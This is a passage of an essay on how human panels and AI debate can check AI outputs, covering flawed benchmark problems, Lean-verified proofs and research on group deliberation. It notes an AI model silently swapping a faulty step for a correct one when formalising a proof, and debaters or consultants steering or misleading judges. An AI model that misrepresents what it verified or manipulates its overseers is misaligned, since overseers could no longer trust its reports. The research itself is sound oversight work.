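OpenAI used a version of the any-one-finds rule in 2024 to build SWE-bench Verified, a test of AI programming ability. In each problem, an AI system has to fix a real fault in an open-source program, and automated tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI had software developers examine 1,699 candidate problems for unclear instructions and unfair tests. Three developers rated each problem separately, and OpenAI used the most severe rating. This removed 68% of the candidates, and OpenAI chose 500 of the rest for the final test.

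In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of these 500 problems and found flaws in at least 59.4% of them, often because the tests rejected correct solutions. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked the flaws they reported. OpenAI had chosen these problems because AI models often failed them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. But the audit found about 82 flawed problems, so at least 16% of the 500 are flawed.

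The original check could have caught most flaws and still left this many. If every removal was justified, the developers would have removed 683 flawed problems for every 1,000 candidates and kept 317, at least 52 of them flawed. They would have caught up to 93% of the flawed problems, but about one in six of the problems they kept would still be flawed because so many candidates were flawed to begin with.

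FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, has a similar history. Specialists wrote the problems for Epoch AI, a research organisation, and other mathematicians reviewed them. A second review of a random sample suggested that about one problem in twenty needed correcting. In June 2026 Epoch released a revision that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The two figures may not count the same kinds of error, and Epoch had added problems in the meantime. If they were comparable, the second review would have caught about one error in eight. Like the overlap estimate, a second review underestimates the number of errors when it misses the same ones as the first.

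### AI-written proofs and their checkers

People wrote the problems in both sets, but mathematicians now also check proofs written by AI systems. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians ran First Proof, a challenge with ten research problems whose solutions they had kept encrypted. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that after experts commented on OpenAI's ten attempts, the company thought at least five were probably correct. It had been confident about another that turned out to be wrong. According to Scientific American, experts began to question some credible-looking solutions almost as soon as the organisers released the answers.

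On October 6, 2026, OpenAI gave mathematicians far more to search when it published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, mostly the work of an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

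OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts and withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to repair proofs. Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, reports that outside experts found the error behind the withdrawals, but Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit.

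Either way, finding one real error was enough to invalidate three manuscripts. The case also shows a weakness of dividing up a review. If three reviewers had each taken one manuscript, two of them could have checked every line of their own and still missed the error, because it was in the manuscript that theirs depended on.

Nobody seems to have counted how many of the 722 manuscripts outsiders have read in full, so the three withdrawals don't give an error rate. The overlap method can't give one either, because it needs at least two independent lists of faults from the same manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors that may be serious. Alex Townsend of Cornell told Retraction Watch that he also expects people to find more errors.

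Some outputs are hard to read, which makes their faults harder to find. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician at Monash University describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Experts who give up partway through can't find the faults in the rest, so adding more experts helps little if they all give up at the same place.

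OpenAI arranged some of the checking for later results in advance. In late October it announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which limits how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. Inc. Russia reports that three specialists agreed to check the proof, including two who helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999. At their request, OpenAI also published the text and a Lean version so that anyone else could look for errors.

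Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI has kept private a 1,147-page proof of a claimed result on Yang–Mills theory, a part of quantum physics, while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. This may spare others from wasting time on a faulty proof, but for now it also limits the search for faults to very few people.

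### What Lean takes over

A Lean proof spells out every step in code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each one follows from the axioms and earlier steps. This replaces the human search for invalid steps. The kernel checks the last step as thoroughly as the first, even in proofs far too long for any panel to check.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, of the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* puts the proof's length at about 17 million lines of Lean code. Reading it at one line per second for eight hours a day would take 590 days. The non-profit organisation that develops Lean ran its checker on the code and said the next day that it had full confidence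 in the proof.

The kernel is a program, so it could have a bug. Programmers have therefore written versions of it in several languages, since a bug in one version is unlikely to be in the others. This is like a panel whose members make different mistakes. In Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says that outsiders tested an earlier OpenAI proof with checkers they had built themselves, and it passed. The proof concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

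Translating an ordinary proof into Lean used to take so much work that few people did it, but AI systems have made it much easier. In *Autoformalization is now very easy*, Armstrong (2026) describes translating his own 145-page paper into 270,000 lines of code in about 36 hours. At that speed, the lack of a Lean version may soon be a reason to suspect a proof, although one mathematician's experience with theorems he knows well may not apply to every field.

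### What Lean leaves to people

*(auto)formalization, but why* (Lee, 2026) explains that when the kernel accepts a proof, this establishes the formal statement relative to the axioms and assumptions used. People still have to decide whether the formal statement is the one they meant to prove. Suppose someone wants to prove that every network of a certain kind has some property, but a typing error in the Lean definition makes it impossible for any network to be of that kind. The formal statement is then true because no such network exists, and the kernel will accept a proof of it.

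Less extreme mismatches have occurred in practice. Users complained in a discussion (Lean community, 2022) that AI researchers had counted olympiad problems as solved when the formal versions were weaker than the originals. For example, a problem might ask for all solutions to an equation, while the formal version requires only a proof that the known solutions work.

A Lean proof can also differ from the written proof it is meant to check. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, a faulty proof of the true claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because at *x* = 0 the expression equals 1 but the product equals −1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the model used the correct factorisation,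 (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean accepted the result, but this did not show that the written proof was correct.

Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. In one place, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. In another, the paper and the Lean code reach different bounds by different arguments. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

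Because of these mismatches, a mathematician who uses the four-derivative bound in another proof is relying on a step that the cited Lean code doesn't establish. To know whether that step is sound, someone still has to search the written argument for faults.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer program could faithfully translate all mathematical prose into formal language, because resolving its ambiguities is harder than any problem a computer can solve. The result covers the general case, so specialists may still be able to compare a particular paper with its Lean version.

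A Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that a result is new. Scientific American reports that the key step in one OpenAI result combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, which the company's first announcement did not seem to acknowledge. Noticing this required people who knew the earlier work.

For a reader who only needs to know whether the theorem is true, Lean can greatly shorten the search. Reviewers need to read the final statement and the definitions it depends on, and check that the code adds no unproved assumptions, which Lean can list automatically. Several people can each read all of this closely. How much there is to read depends on the theorem. The Riemann Hypothesis takes only a few lines to state, using definitions already in Lean's shared library. The Navier–Stokes problem needs precise definitions of a fluid flow, a smooth solution and a breakdown, any of which could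 contain a mistake. Superinteressante reports that mathematicians still disagree over whether OpenAI's proof answers the original question.

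## Discussion before the verdict

Deliberation is discussion among reviewers before the final verdict. Unlike a vote, it lets reviewers give one another their reasons. For example, mathematicians can explain why they disagree about whether a Lean proof answers the original question. One reviewer may know a fact that the others lack, or may show them that their reason for approving an output is bad. A correct minority can even persuade a confident majority. But reviewers who have talked no longer judge independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had agreed before talking.

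### When the truth wins

Psychologists have often studied discussion with a puzzle called the Wason selection task. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must decide which cards to turn over to test the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". Many people choose E and 4, but the correct answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and no letter behind the 4 could.

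Moshman and Geil (1998) gave the task to college students. Only 9% of those who worked alone chose the right cards, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. Later experiments by other researchers found smaller but still large differences (9% against 50%, and 20% against 63%).

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin described such results with a rule called "truth wins". A group succeeds if at least one member has the right answer, because that member can show the others why it is right. The formula for pooled faults, 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ, therefore also applies here, with *q* as each member's chance of solving the problem alone. If *q* is 9%, a group of five has a 38% chance of solving it and a group of six has a 43% chance.

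Moshman and Geil's groups did much better than that. Moshman and Geil concluded that group members had worked out the answer together, and that imitation and peer pressure did not explain the result. Luck may have contributed, since only 32 students worked alone. If the true individual success rate was 20%, the predicted rate under "truth wins" would be 67% for groups of five and 74% for groups of six.

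Thinking harder alone doesn't seem to have the same effect as discussion. *Thinking together* (Carbone, Marcatto and Ferrante, 2026) describes experiments by Trouche and colleagues in which only 5% of people changed their answer to a reasoning problem after explaining it. Those who gave the intuitive wrong answer were highly confident in it, but small-group discussion often corrected them.

People can learn from exchanging information even when they are competing. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation*, Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) replaced group discussion of the Wason task with competitive auctions, and participants learned just as much. The researchers credit pooled information and the feedback participants got from their earnings. Reviewers of a new AI output can pool information, but they usually get no such feedback.

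### When nobody can recognise the right argument

Laughlin and Ellis set out four conditions under which a member can demonstrate a right answer to the rest of the group. The group must share a way of reasoning about the problem and have enough information to solve it. The member with the right answer must be able and willing to explain it, and the others must know enough to recognise that it is right. The Wason task meets the last condition because anyone can imagine turning over the 7, but the hearsay question did not meet it for laypeople.

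Suppose five people review an output and one of them objects to it. The panel rejects the output if at least two of the other four accept the objection. The table shows how often this happens if the four decide separately.

| Chance that each member accepts a right objection | Chance that each accepts a wrong one | Right objection succeeds | Wrong objection succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 99.6% | 5% |
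| 60% | 40% | 82% | 52% |
| 50% | 50% | 69% | 69% |

In the last row, discussion spreads whichever objection someone happens to raise, and the panel learns nothing about the output. If members also find fluent speakers more convincing, the verdict depends on who speaks most fluently.

When no member of a panel can check an output, more discussion can make the panel more confident without making it more accurate. Discussion can still help if it leads members to admit that they can't check the output. Five people who each approved a proof because "the steps look standard" may notice, when they share their reasons, that none of them checked the steps. They can then send the proof to a specialist or look for smaller parts that one of them can check. This requires someone to say "I don't know", which members are unlikely to do if the panel accepts only votes for or against.

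### Facts that only one member knows

Even members who could recognise the decisive fact may never hear it. Suppose three reviewers assess an AI-written report that recommends a supplier. All three know the same two points in the supplier's favour. One also knows about a security problem, another about a debt, and the third about a lawsuit. If they count every point equally, each sees two reasons to approve the report and one to reject it, so they approve it unanimously, even though together they know three reasons to reject it and only two to approve it.

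Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. Stasser and Titus (1985) tested it by asking groups of four students to choose one of three candidates for student president. When every member had read all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers gave each member only some of that candidate's good points, so that most members began by preferring someone else, the share fell to 18%. These groups could have pieced together the full profile by talking, but they seldom did.

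Shared facts come up more often partly because more people can mention them. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact known to one member of a four-person group comes up 30% of the time, and a fact known to all four comes up 76% of the time. The discussion then mostly repeats what everybody already knew. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies and found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups with full information.

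Initial disagreement helps groups find the right answer. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) gave 135 groups of three hidden profiles, tasks in which members must pool their information to identify the best option. Groups whose members all began by favouring the same wrong option hardly ever found the right one. Groups that began divided did better, even when no member had favoured the right option. A panel that starts out unanimous may therefore have the most to gain from comparing its members' information, although its agreement makes this seem least necessary.

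None of these groups were checking AI work, and the researchers designed the profiles to mislead. But experts from different fields who review the same output are quite likely to know different things about it.

### Seeing what others think

In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people compared the lengths of lines, a task they almost never got wrong alone. When several others, acting on Asch's instructions, first announced the same wrong answer, people agreed with it about a third of the time. They agreed much less often if they could write their answer privately or if one other person gave the right answer.

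People can also follow others without any pressure to conform, because they think the others may be right. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested this in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, with 144 students in Zurich in sessions of twelve. The students sat in separate cubicles and estimated six quantities, such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. They answered each question five times and earned money for coming close to the truth. Between rounds, depending on the question, they saw the average of the twelve estimates, every estimate, or nothing.

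When the students saw others' estimates, their own moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's collective error did not fall significantly. Lorenz and colleagues also point out that the truth tended to lie near the edge of the narrower range or outside it, so anyone who treated that range as a measure of uncertainty would have been misled. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes the same danger in crowds that start with a shared bias, where estimates gather around a wrong value and look like agreement.

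The experiment is weaker evidence against discussion than it may seem, because the students saw only numbers, without reasons, and did not discuss them. The average they saw was also a poor guide, because a few people guessed far too high. The actual number of murders was 198, but the mean of the first estimates was 838 and the median was 170.

Convergence can also make individual reviewers more accurate, even when the group's average doesn't improve. In the earlier example, three reviewers gave 40, 70 and 85 to a report that deserved 60. If all three move to their average of 65, the group's error doesn't change, but the members' average squared error falls from 375 to 25. *The Crowd Classification Problem* (Becker, Guilbeault and Smith, 2021) notes that individuals in Lorenz and colleagues' experiment did benefit in this way. An organiser who wants better individual reviewers may therefore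 welcome convergence, but it removes the spread in scores that would have indicated how far to trust the group's average.

### How discussion changes a yes-or-no vote

People who disagree on an estimate can settle on a value in between, which a yes-or-no vote doesn't allow. Becker and colleagues argue that when people exchange opinions before such a vote, the majority will most likely grow, whether or not it is right. Members of the majority have little reason to switch, so most of the people who change sides come from the minority. When a wrong majority grows this way, more people end up wrong and the group looks more certain.

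This can happen even when people exchange numbers and their average improves. Suppose an output is faulty, and five reviewers put the probability that it is sound at 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.45 and 0.40. Their average is 0.63, and they would approve it by three votes to two. After comparing numbers, they move to 0.65, 0.60, 0.55, 0.53 and 0.52. Their average falls to 0.57, which is closer to the truth, but all five would now approve the output. Becker and colleagues therefore advise groups that must vote to keep their members independent. Groups that can decide in another way, such as by averaging, have more to gain when members learn from one another.

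Free conversation may work differently, because people can explain why they disagree. In *Getting it right*, Burdea and Woon (2025) had 250 students in Pittsburgh judge whether political and general-knowledge statements were true. Groups of five either voted immediately or first chatted by text for up to three minutes. Chatting raised the accuracy of the groups' decisions from 53% to 60% overall. It raised accuracy from 22% to 44% on hard statements, which most students had misjudged beforehand, but lowered it from 92% to 83% on easy ones.

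The loss on easy statements is puzzling at first, because individual votes on them became slightly more accurate after chatting. The middle column of the table shows how often a majority of five would be right if its members had the accuracy in the first column and voted independently. (This is only approximate, since statements within each group varied in difficulty.)

| Statements | Individual votes right | Majority right if independent | Group decisions right |
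|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, no chat | 77% | 92% | 92% |
| Easy, after chat | 81% | 95% | 83% |
| Medium, no chat | 52% | 54% | 52% |
| Medium, after chat | 57% | 63% | 56% |
| Hard, no chat | 33% | 20% | 22% |
| Hard, after chat | 44% | 39% | 44% |

Without chat, the groups did about as well as Condorcet's formula predicts. After chatting, a group's decision was right about as often as a single member's vote, as one would expect if the five members nearly always voted alike. In effect, the chat replaced five votes with one better-informed vote. That is worse on easy statements, where independent voting improves accuracy, and better on hard statements, where independent voting reduces it.

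The gain on hard statements goes against the prediction that discussion strengthens a wrong majority. Students used the messages to share facts, raise doubts and reason together, which may explain the gain. But 44% is still worse than tossing a coin, so the groups remained unreliable on hard statements. Burdea and Woon sorted the statements by difficulty only after seeing the students' answers, and they describe this part of the analysis as exploratory.

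### Small groups within a large crowd

The best-known result in favour of discussion comes from Navajas and colleagues (2018), who asked a crowd of 5,180 at a live event general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and agreed on an answer, and finally answered alone again. The average of four group answers, which drew on twenty people, was more accurate than the average of thousands of first answers.

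An average of thousands of answers contains almost no random error, so the groups can only have beaten that average by reducing a bias that most of the crowd shared. A group might do this by reasoning from something its members know, such as the height of one storey of a building. It might also discard absurd guesses, in which case taking the crowd's median would give some of the same improvement with less effort.

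The groups also worked separately, so one group's mistake could not spread to the others, as it could have in a single conversation among twenty people. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) cites several replications with people and reports that mixed groups of language models also gained from deliberation, while groups of copies of one model did not.

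Research on the wider question has had similar results, with exceptions. Burdea and Woon, citing a short review by Mercier and Claidière (2022), conclude that most experiments find that discussion helps both individuals and groups. The studies that find harm tend to be theoretical, use simulations, or show people others' answers without letting them talk freely. Mercier and Claidière's own experiments used groups of a few dozen to about two hundred people. Discussion improved the groups' collective answers to logical and mathematical problems, and either improved their answers to factual questions or made no difference.

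Who talks to whom may matter as much as whether people talk. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. They found that the effect of social influence depends on the combination of how concentrated influence is in a few people and how the first estimates are distributed. A senior engineer whose opinion everyone adopts could therefore help one panel and harm another, depending on what the rest would have said without her.

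### Lies, false news and disputed labels

A few experiments come closer to checking AI work, because participants had to decide whether to believe something. In *Group discussion improves lie detection*, Klein and Epley (2015) showed people videos of speakers who were either lying or telling the truth. In the first experiment, groups of three were right 61.7% of the time and individuals 53.6%, according to Pacific Standard's *Lie Detection Takes a Village*. Pooling the individuals' answers without discussion yielded only 54%. Voting could hardly have done better, since the majority of three independent people who are each right 53.6% of the time is right only 55% of the time.

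The improvement came almost entirely from lies, which groups identified correctly 63.9% of the time and individuals 51.2%. Groups of six did no better than groups of three, according to Scientific American. Business Standard reports that groups scored 53.2% and individuals 48.7% on high-stakes lies, so discussion brought groups only slightly above chance. Klein and Epley attribute the advantage to observations that come up in conversation, rather than to groups finding and following their best member.

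Discussion did not beat voting when individuals were better at the task. In an experiment at Stanford University, 124 students working alone and 40 groups of three judged whether social media posts were true. Each individual or group saw ten posts.

| | All posts | False posts | True posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 76% | 82% | 70% |
| Groups that discussed | 80% | 90% | 71% |
| Majority of three individuals, simulated | 84% | 90% | 77% |

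The groups detected more false posts than individuals did, but no more than a simulated majority vote. Across all posts, the vote was more accurate than the groups, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The groups also had to reach a consensus, which may have lowered their accuracy. Together with the lie detection results, this suggests that discussion helps most when single reviewers' accuracy is close to chance, because voting then improves accuracy very little.

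Carbone and colleagues let participants keep separate opinions. They had 111 students rate four news items alone. The students then either discussed each item in groups of three for six minutes or wrote down their reasons alone, and rated it again privately. After discussion, the accuracy of fake news ratings rose from 3.84 to 4.35 on a six-point scale. After writing alone, it rose from 3.88 to 4.08, which was not a significant change. Ratings of real news became slightly less accurate overall, though not significantly, so some of the gain may reflect greater suspicion of all news. The result is preliminary because only two of the items were fake.

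Reading other people's reasons without talking to them seems to do little. Hamlin, Bolger and colleagues, in *Structured Groups Make More Accurate Veracity Judgments Than Individuals*, asked 250 people which of 16 holiday stories were invented. Most of them then saw the verdicts and reasons of 1, 5, 9 or 13 others and could revise their answers. Accuracy rose from 64.6% to 66.6% across all conditions, and the number of others made no significant difference. The verdicts they saw were right about 70% of the time, so copying one at random would have been more accurate than their revised answers. A comparison group saw only summaries of the stories, and its improvement was not significantly smaller than that of people who saw one other person's reasons (p = 0.051). Even the small overall gain may therefore come partly from reconsidering the stories.

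Hamlin and colleagues also mention two studies in which groups that talked together were no better than individuals at detecting lies. One tested only pairs, and the other used only two speakers, so its result may have depended on how those two came across.

People who label data for training AI systems face similar disputes. Schaekermann and colleagues (2018) had online workers discuss texts they had labelled differently, in one task with an objective answer and one that required interpretation. Discussion could make answers more accurate, but it did not resolve every case. The outcome depended on how far the workers disagreed at the start, why they disagreed, and how much and how well they argued. If one worker overlooked a sentence, pointing to it settles the disagreement. But if two workers understand "sarcastic" differently, neither has made a mistake, and forcing them to agree would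 hide a problem with the instructions.

### Private verdict, discussion, private verdict

These findings suggest that panels checking AI outputs could use a procedure similar to the Delphi method, which researchers developed in the 1950s and 1960s to let experts learn from one another with less pressure to conform.

Each reviewer first examines the output alone and writes down a probability that it is sound, along with every fault found and every fact relied on. Becker and colleagues conclude from several experiments that exchanging numerical estimates usually helps when people have formed their own first. Reviewers also record faults and facts because of the hidden-profile studies. If the security problem, the debt and the lawsuit are already on paper, nobody has to remember to mention them.

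The panel then discusses the points on which its members differ, including facts that appear on only one list. The Wason studies and the lie detection experiments support talking at this stage, and Hamlin and colleagues' small gains suggest that circulating the written reasons is not enough. It helps to let each member speak in turn before open discussion, as Carbone and colleagues did, and to start with the minority. If everyone agrees and the lists contain nothing new, the panel can usually skip the discussion, since chatting made Burdea and Woon's groups worse on easy statements. But agreement doesn't prove that an output is easy, so the organiser should look at the reasons people gave. If five people approve an output and there is no sign that anyone checked the calculations, the organiser has reason to find another reviewer.

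After the discussion, each reviewer gives a second verdict in private. Asch's results support this step, because a reviewer who was only being polite can return to the original opinion. Experiments by Navajas and colleagues and by Carbone and colleagues both used this sequence, and private judgements improved in both. Reviewers should also say what changed their minds, because being shown the line that fails is a much better reason than hearing that everyone else thought so.

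How to combine the second verdicts depends on the kind of fault. A confirmed fatal fault should decide the outcome, however the reviewers vote. On matters of judgement, Becker and colleagues' analysis favours averaging the reviewers' probabilities over counting yes-or-no votes. The organiser should also keep the first verdicts, because a panel that moved from three against two to unanimous approval has not produced five independent approvals. Burdea and Woon's figures suggest that its verdict may be worth little more than one independent approval. Navajas and colleagues' result suggests that an organiser with ten reviewers would do better to form two panels that never meet and compare their conclusions.

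Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure on AI outputs, and discussion takes time that could go to more independent reviews. Five people who talk for ten minutes use fifty minutes of working time, enough for two more people to review the output for twenty minutes each. The extra reviews are probably a better use of that time when most reviewers can judge the output alone. Discussion is more promising when reviewers disagree and at least one of them can show the others why.

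## Panels that judge debates between AI systems

Some questions may be so hard that no human reviewer can show the others why an answer is wrong. Researchers have proposed AI debate, in which a second AI system takes on that job and either a person or another AI system acts as judge.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game between two AI systems. Both see the question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge picks the winner. One system's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. If the question is where to go on holiday, one system might answer Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate has now narrowed to how long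 a passport takes, so the judge doesn't have to compare everything about the two places.

In theory, this lets a judge settle questions far too large to check directly. Suppose one system, Alice, states how many prime numbers there are below a trillion. She must also give the count for each half of that range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those two counts is wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, points to it. Alice then splits that half in two, and after about forty rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and test whether that number is prime.

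Debate relies on the central claim of Irving and colleagues that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. It also relies on the judge getting the last step right. Testing a number is mechanical, but a judge can be wrong about other things, such as a question about passports, and a debater who knows which mistakes a judge tends to make can steer the argument towards them.

### One judge at a time

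Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge asks it questions. Researchers assign the system the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would score 50%. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many errors in consultancies with human judges arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. The comparison with consultancy comes from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Michael and colleagues. In that study, judges decided when to end each debate and lost points for every extra round.

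The best-known result in favour of debate comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Judges answered questions about a story that only the AI systems could read and quote from, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges were right 60% of the time unaided, 78% with consultancy and 88% with debate. AI judges were right 48%, 54% and 76% of the time in the same conditions. More persuasive debaters made the AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate.

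Debate looks less useful when the judge can already see everything the debaters see. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that debate in this setting did not consistently beat asking an AI judge the question directly. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a setup in which one model answered a programming or logic problem, a critic argued for or against the answer, and a weaker model judged it. Debate clearly beat consultancy in three of five pairings of models, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge usually checked what the critic said.

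In the two pairings where debate failed, judges checked far less often. One critic correctly pointed out that a program gave the wrong result when its input was zero. The judge wrongly wrote that the program treated zero as a special case, then rejected the objection with high confidence. A human panel might do better, because only one member has to run the program with a zero and show the others the result.

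The value of longer debates is less clear. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals added nothing once the judge had read the critic's first message. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues weakened the judge and found that the first debater's rebuttal nearly made up for the lost ability. Their experiment used debates to train models, while Elasky and colleagues only used them to judge answers.

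Judges' existing beliefs also matter. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), by Rahman and colleagues, reports that people judging debates on disputed factual claims were right 70.1% of the time, compared with 78.5% for AI judges instructed to take on human profiles and beliefs.

### An experiment with human panels

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues, is the most direct test of human panels as judges of AI debates. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted it in 2026. The paper reports 507 participants, although the sample sizes in its results tables add up to 493. The participants judged claims on ten scientific and technical topics, such as quantum computers and images of black holes. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

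Each participant first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has built a reliable one. Roughly half held the true belief, partly because the researchers randomly dropped some responses to balance the groups. Participants then chose between two more specific claims and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. For supersonic aircraft, the claims were that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and that it funded research but gave up because such flights were not viable.

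They then read a three-round debate, with at most 100 words per debater in each round, and answered again. The debater defending the ban cited Concorde. The other debater, who had not yet seen that argument, wrote, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Participants had agreed not to look anything up, and the debaters, unlike Khan and colleagues' debaters, had no tool for proving that a quotation or fact was genuine.

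| Who gave the verdict | Sample | Before | After debate or consultancy | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judges, consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Single judges, debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Single judges, tested on a related claim | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| People in human discussion rooms | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| People in rooms with two AI judges | 105 people | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
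| Majority vote of three | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Confidence-weighted vote of three | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

Consultancy left people no more accurate, but raised their average confidence from 57 to 73. Debate raised single judges' accuracy by 16 percentage points, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.028). Some of that gain could be due to unusually low initial accuracy, because a debate that left everyone guessing at random would also have raised accuracy from 41% to 50%.

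The people in both kinds of discussion room also read and judged a debate in the same way before any discussion began. Their accuracy rose less at that stage, by 11 and 4 points, and neither gain was significant on its own. Across all three experiments, 58 of the 324 people changed from a wrong answer to a right one, and 25 changed from right to wrong. Accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. This gain of about ten points is therefore a better estimate of how much debate helped an individual than the sixteen points in the paper's summary.

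The correct answers are also open to some doubt. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves from sources such as NASA and did not have specialists check them. One general statement they labeled true is that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs, but a careful participant could object that this depends on what counts as an organ.

### How much the vote adds

The votes in the table were simulated from individual verdicts. Both kinds of vote show gains of 19 points, so voting appears to be the most successful method in the table. Carro and colleagues sorted 216 people from the three experiments into groups of three who had read the same debate, then worked out how each group would have voted. They used the independent verdicts people gave after the debate but before any discussion. A majority vote could not tie, because each group had three members and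 there were two possible answers. The weighted vote used each person's stated confidence as the weight.

The same 216 people also improved individually. After the debate, 43 had changed from wrong to right and 15 from right to wrong, a net gain of 13 percentage points. Most of the vote's gain therefore came from the debate itself.

Voting can also exaggerate such a gain because it lowers accuracy when members are mostly wrong and raises it when they are mostly right. If the 216 people started at 48.5% accuracy, like the full sample of 324, their individual accuracy rose to about 61%. The vote would then have started five points below individual accuracy and finished one point above it, so much of its larger improvement would reflect how badly it did before the debate.

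After the debate, the majority vote was about one percentage point more accurate than individual judges, and the weighted vote was four points more accurate. These margins use the paper's individual accuracy of 61.3%, which comes from a sample that overlaps with the voting groups. Compared with the 58.6% individual accuracy for all 324 people, the margins are four and seven points.

Carro and colleagues tested whether each method's accuracy changed significantly after the debate, but they did not test either margin. The votes became more accurate, but the tests do not establish that they beat individuals. With only 72 groups, the 95% margin of error on the vote's accuracy is about 11 points in each direction, so even a seven-point advantage could be chance. The weighted vote leads the plain majority by two groups, with 47 correct against 45.

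The small margin does not rule out a modest benefit from voting. If three people were each right 61.3% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right 66.7% of the time. The observed 62.5% is lower, as expected if people who read the same debate tend to fall for the same arguments, but this difference, too, could easily be due to chance.

Weighting votes by confidence might help. In the overlapping sample, people who rated their confidence at 75 or higher were right 74% of the time, compared with 61.3% for everyone. The data are public, so someone could form every possible group of three from people who read the same debate and compare each group's vote with its members' accuracy. This would use the data more fully than a single arrangement into 72 groups.

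### Panels that start with the wrong belief

The 62.5% average combines very different results. After the debate, the majority vote was right 83% of the time in panels where most members began with the true general belief. It was right only 42% of the time in panels where most began with the false one, up from 19% before the debate.

Individuals differed less than groups. In the three experiments, people with the true general belief were right 70% of the time after the debate, while people with the false one were right 44% of the time. Voting seems to have strengthened whichever belief the majority already held, though the groups were often mixed and the comparison is rough.

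The overall figure also depends on the researchers' choice to use 36 panels of each kind. If four-fifths of the panels had started with a false majority, the same results would give an overall accuracy of 50%.

### What discussion added

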